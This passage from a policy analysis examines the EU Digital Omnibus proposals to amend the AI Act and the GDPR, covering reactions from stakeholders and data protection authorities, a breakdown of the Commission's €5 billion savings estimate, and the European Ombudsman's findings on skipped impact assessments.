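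They proposed helping firms with better guidance and tools instead of new laws. The European Commission recorded similar advice in its staff working document, writing that stakeholders often saw simplification as "less about modifying the rules, and more about providing clarity". It planned at least nine sets of guidelines on the AI Act alone.

The letter overstated one risk when it warned that AI developers would be able to "unilaterally and secretly exempt themselves from all obligations". The 2024 AI Act already let developers judge their own systems not to be high-risk. Without registration, they would still have had to document their reasons and show them to the authorities on request. But the public would no longer have been able to see these decisions, and the authorities would have had to know which developers to ask.

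The objections to the GDPR changes are more fundamental, especially those to the new definition of personal data. The GDPR protects only personal data, so a narrower definition weakens every right in it. If a hospital replaces patients' names with codes and passes the records to a software company, these pseudonymised records have generally remained personal data. Under the proposal, they would no longer count as personal data for the company if it was not reasonably likely to be able to identify the patients. The Commission said it was following a recent ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. Renaissance Numérique (2026), a French think tank that considered several of the AI Act changes useful, called this a "questionable reading" of the case law that would create major legal uncertainty.

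Another change would let AI developers process sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, if it was in their training data only incidentally. *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), by the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, reported noyb's warning that AI systems could then reveal personal data to other users or give false information about people.

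The Commission also wanted to let organisations refuse people's requests for their own data if the purpose was not data protection. Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights as workers. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, reported on a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

Opponents of the AI omnibus wrote again shortly before final negotiations began in March 2026. In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, 40 organisations asked Parliament, the Council and the Commission to reject it altogether. They objected that the delay would leave people without timely protection from systems such as biometric identification and AI in schools. They welcomed Parliament and the Council's decision to keep registration, but criticised both for wanting to drop two items from the form: the countries where a system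 is on sale and the developer's reason for considering it exempt.

EDRi's *AI Omnibus*, a separate appeal from 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals, argues that ending the registration requirement would have "negligible benefits for companies". The Commission's own estimate of the savings, €148,500 a year for the whole EU, supports this.

### The Commission's reply

The European Commission described its amendments as "technical in their nature". They were meant to adjust the rules without changing their objectives or the standard of protection for fundamental rights. The Commission said its proposed exemptions covered cases with little risk, such as cookies that count visits or AI systems that carry out preparatory tasks. It defended the delay by arguing that firms would face higher costs and more uncertainty if they had to comply before the standards were ready.

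This defence is strongest for the delay. Standards and enforcement authorities were both running late, so keeping the original date would have given people less protection in practice than the law promised. It would still have given them some protection, because firms can test their data and arrange human oversight without a standard.

The word "technical" fits the GDPR changes less well. In the same document, the Commission wrote that the amendments focus on "unlocking opportunities in the use of data", partly to support AI development. To achieve that, it has to change what firms may do with people's data.

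### Industry wanted more, though not all of it

According to the Jacques Delors Centre, technology and business groups welcomed the narrower definition of personal data. Many industry representatives had demanded the delay to the high-risk rules and pressed for a longer one. The telecoms association Connect Europe supported ending the AI literacy duty and the registration of exempted systems.

Other reactions were more mixed. The German digital association Bitkom liked the direction of the cookie changes but complained that the rules would remain fragmented. German industry associations said the new rules on access to users' devices and on automatic privacy signals would make the law more complicated. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, warned the Commission against creating "new advantages for foreign tech incumbents".

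Corporate Europe Observatory made a related accusation in a study that found the proposals closely aligned with the lobbying positions of large technology companies. The similarities show that these companies got much of what they wanted, but do not prove that lobbying was the reason, since many European firms had asked for the same changes. Large technology companies would also not necessarily receive most of the €5 billion. The Commission's formula spreads the cookie savings over about two million websites. Large AI developers would benefit mainly from the GDPR changes, whose value the Commission did not estimate in money.

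### The data protection authorities

The most informative assessments come from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. They published a joint opinion on the AI omnibus on 21 January 2026, according to the legal news site Mondaq, and another on the data omnibus in February.

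EU data protection authorities strongly opposed the new definition of personal data. In passages quoted by the Jacques Delors Centre, they described it as "going far beyond a technical amendment" and further than the Court of Justice had. They also questioned whether the law needed a new legal basis for AI training or new limits on people's access to their data, according to noyb's *EU DPAs reject many proposed changes to the GDPR* (2026).

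But they supported parts of the package. They favoured adding a definition of scientific research to the GDPR, provided that it was precise, because research is exempt from many of the law's requirements. They also favoured an exception for sensitive data that AI developers process incidentally, with a clearer scope and better safeguards. On the AI omnibus, they wanted firms to keep the duties to ensure AI literacy and to register exempted systems, and they were concerned about the delay's effect on fundamental rights.

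A narrower GDPR would reduce the data protection authorities' powers, so they have an interest in opposing it. But they support some of the exceptions, which makes it hard to dismiss their criticism as opposition to any change.

The member states have since accepted part of it. Their October 2026 position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The Irish trade minister, Helen McEntee, said the agreement would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights" (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026).

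In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv called the Council's retreat a step in entirely the wrong direction. Privacy advocates were also dissatisfied, but they focused on AI training, which the Council still wants to make easier. After seeing a leaked Irish draft, noyb had already accused the governments in *EU-Mitgliedstaaten planen „digitale Enteignung“* of planning a "digital expropriation" of Europeans.

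### Sorting the €5 billion

The table below sorts the €5 billion by what the Commission proposed to do with each duty. We did the sorting and recalculated the sums from the Commission's figures.

| What happens to the duty | Measures | Total by 2029 (€ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same duty, less work | Single-entry point for incident reports | 124.6 | 2.5% |
| Narrowed | Harmless cookies, older cloud contracts, documentation by small mid-caps | 3,483.5 | 69.0% |
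| Removed | AI literacy duty, registration of exempted AI systems | 668.7 | 13.2% |
| Postponed | High-risk rules | 612.0 | 12.1% |
| Not sorted | Other data rules | 162.0 | 3.2% |

By this count, about 94% of the savings come from narrowing, removing or postponing duties. The single-entry point is the only large measure that would keep all of firms' current duties and make them faster to carry out. The unsorted items include a narrower duty to share data with governments, but also lower fees for small mid-caps to access public data, which leave firms' duties unchanged.

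Berjon, a specialist in technology policy, reached a similar judgement on the data omnibus in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (2026), without using the savings figures. Berjon found that a few provisions truly simplify the law, but that more would work against the Commission's own aims.

The result depends heavily on cookies, which account for €2,460 million of the savings. The proposal narrows a duty by removing a legal requirement to ask for consent. But the savings would go to websites that could drop their banners because they use only harmless cookies, and their visitors would lose little by not being asked. Counting the cookie change as simplification would raise simplification's share of the savings from 2.5% to about 51%.

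EDRi and its allies would object that the exemption could grow in practice. They described the ePrivacy rule as the only clear one that stops companies and governments from constantly tracking people on their devices. Exceptions make a rule harder to enforce, because an authority has to find out what a cookie does before it can tell whether the website needed consent. The Commission did not estimate how often websites would misuse the exemption.

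Whether the high-risk delay counts as simplification is also debatable, but for a different reason. Its €612 million saving is the extra cost of complying without standards, so firms would perform the same duties later for less money. But the delay suspends those duties for everyone, including firms that could have met them on time. If both the delay and the cookie change counted as simplification, the share would rise to about 63%.

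The cloud exemption is more clearly deregulation, because it takes some contracts out of the switching rules. Customers under those contracts, who are often businesses too, would go without some of the terms that make it easier to change providers, so part of what cloud providers save could be a loss to other firms.

Classifying a change as simplification or deregulation does not show whether the duty was worth its cost. If the literacy duty mostly led firms to buy training that taught their staff nothing, then removing it would be deregulation and still a good decision. A registration requirement that costs €100 per firm may be worth keeping even if it only occasionally helps an authority find a dangerous system. Lawmakers need an estimate of what each duty achieves to decide such cases, and the Commission did not provide one.

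### What the estimate leaves out

The Jacques Delors Centre argued that the Commission had presented a savings analysis as a cost-benefit analysis. It said the Commission had left out what firms spend adapting to new rules, what authorities spend enforcing them, and what consumers spend finding information that firms no longer have to disclose.

In its guidance, the Better Regulation Toolbox, the Commission tells officials to assess indirect costs and benefits as well as estimating savings, because this "guarantees that cost savings do not reduce regulatory benefits". In the staff working document, the Commission mentioned adaptation costs only once, in the conclusion, where it expected them to be limited because the amendments were targeted.

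The AI literacy duty shows how a saving for firms can become a cost for public authorities. The Commission and national governments would almost certainly have had to spend money to offer training and information in firms' place, but the Commission subtracted nothing for this from its estimated savings. Similarly, an authority that can no longer look up exempted AI systems in a database has to find them another way.

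Adaptation costs could also reduce the cookie saving, which is the largest. Before removing a banner, a website owner has to check which cookies the site uses and whether each is exempt. If this cost an average of €100 for each of the roughly two million websites, the total would be about €205 million, or a twelfth of the saving. The €100 is only an illustration, but even a cost several times as high would leave most of the saving.

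It is unclear whether the GDPR changes would raise or lower firms' costs. The Commission expected clearer rules to reduce spending on legal advice, but it did not estimate the saving. The data protection authorities expected the new definition of personal data to make the law harder to apply, in which case firms would need more legal advice.

The Delors Centre did not estimate any of the missing costs, so its criticism shows that the net effect on the economy is unknown, but not that the costs exceed the savings. The criticism is also stronger for some measures than for others. The single-entry point would take away little that anyone values, whereas the high-risk rules exist to prevent harm to people, and delaying them leaves more time in which that harm can happen.

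### Why there was no impact assessment

An impact assessment would normally have covered these questions. The Commission said it did not need one because the amendments were targeted and technical and left no policy options worth comparing. The Jacques Delors Centre replied that the Commission could at least have compared the amendments with leaving the law unchanged, and could have examined how the delay would affect people exposed to high-risk AI.

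The Commission has also agreed with Parliament and the Council to assess initiatives likely to have significant economic, environmental or social impacts. The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission says will save businesses billions, very likely meets that threshold.

The omission could have legal consequences. EU laws must be proportionate, meaning they may not go further than their aims require. The Court of Justice does not always insist on a formal impact assessment, but lawmakers must have enough information to judge proportionality. The Delors Centre warned that opponents could challenge the new laws on this ground, which would prolong the uncertainty the package was supposed to end. It suggested that members of Parliament request their own assessment of the most important changes in the data omnibus. Parliament has done this before, for two proposals on migrant smuggling that the Commission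 had presented without an impact assessment.

Those proposals were among three sets that the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, examined after complaints from civil society groups. The other two sets covered farm policy and, in the first omnibus, sustainability reporting and related duties. The Ombudsman investigates poor administration in EU institutions but cannot overrule them. Her *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025), published six days after the Digital Omnibus, found that the shortcomings in all three cases together amounted to maladministration.

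The Commission had skipped impact assessments because it considered the proposals urgent. Anjinho found its idea of urgency broad enough to cover almost anything. For the first omnibus, the Commission gave its departments less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment on the draft. It argued that its Better Regulation rules are a set of tools, not binding law. Anjinho answered that institutions must follow the rules they set for themselves.

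These findings do not apply directly to the Digital Omnibus, because the Commission justified skipping the impact assessment on the grounds that the changes were technical, not urgent. That justification may soon have a firmer basis in the Commission's rules. In April 2026, the Commission announced a separate category of "targeted initiatives", defined as "those that do not significantly alter the policy objectives of existing legislation". The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, would make only recommendations on these initiatives and would still issue formal opinions on major ones.

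The definition repeats the Commission's test for simplification, so a proposal could remove many duties and still qualify, as long as the law's stated objectives stayed the same. The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, closed the three cases on 23 June with her *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026). She welcomed the Commission's promise to record and explain its exemptions, but considered its plans, including those for targeted initiatives, too vague to judge.

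A newer inquiry by Anjinho touches on the Digital Omnibus, though she has not ruled on the Omnibus itself. The inquiry concerns "reality checks", meetings in which the Commission asks company staff about the obstacles they face in applying EU law. The Commission exempts these meetings from its lobbying transparency rules because it says it uses them only to gather facts. A civil society organisation complained that the results were one-sided and gave the Digital Omnibus as an example. In a letter of 2 July 2026, Anjinho asked the Commission to reply by 18 September with a list of all such meetings since the start of 2025 and the names of participants it had not disclosed (Anjinho, 2026, *How the European Commission ensures that 'reality check' consultations meet transparency requirements*).
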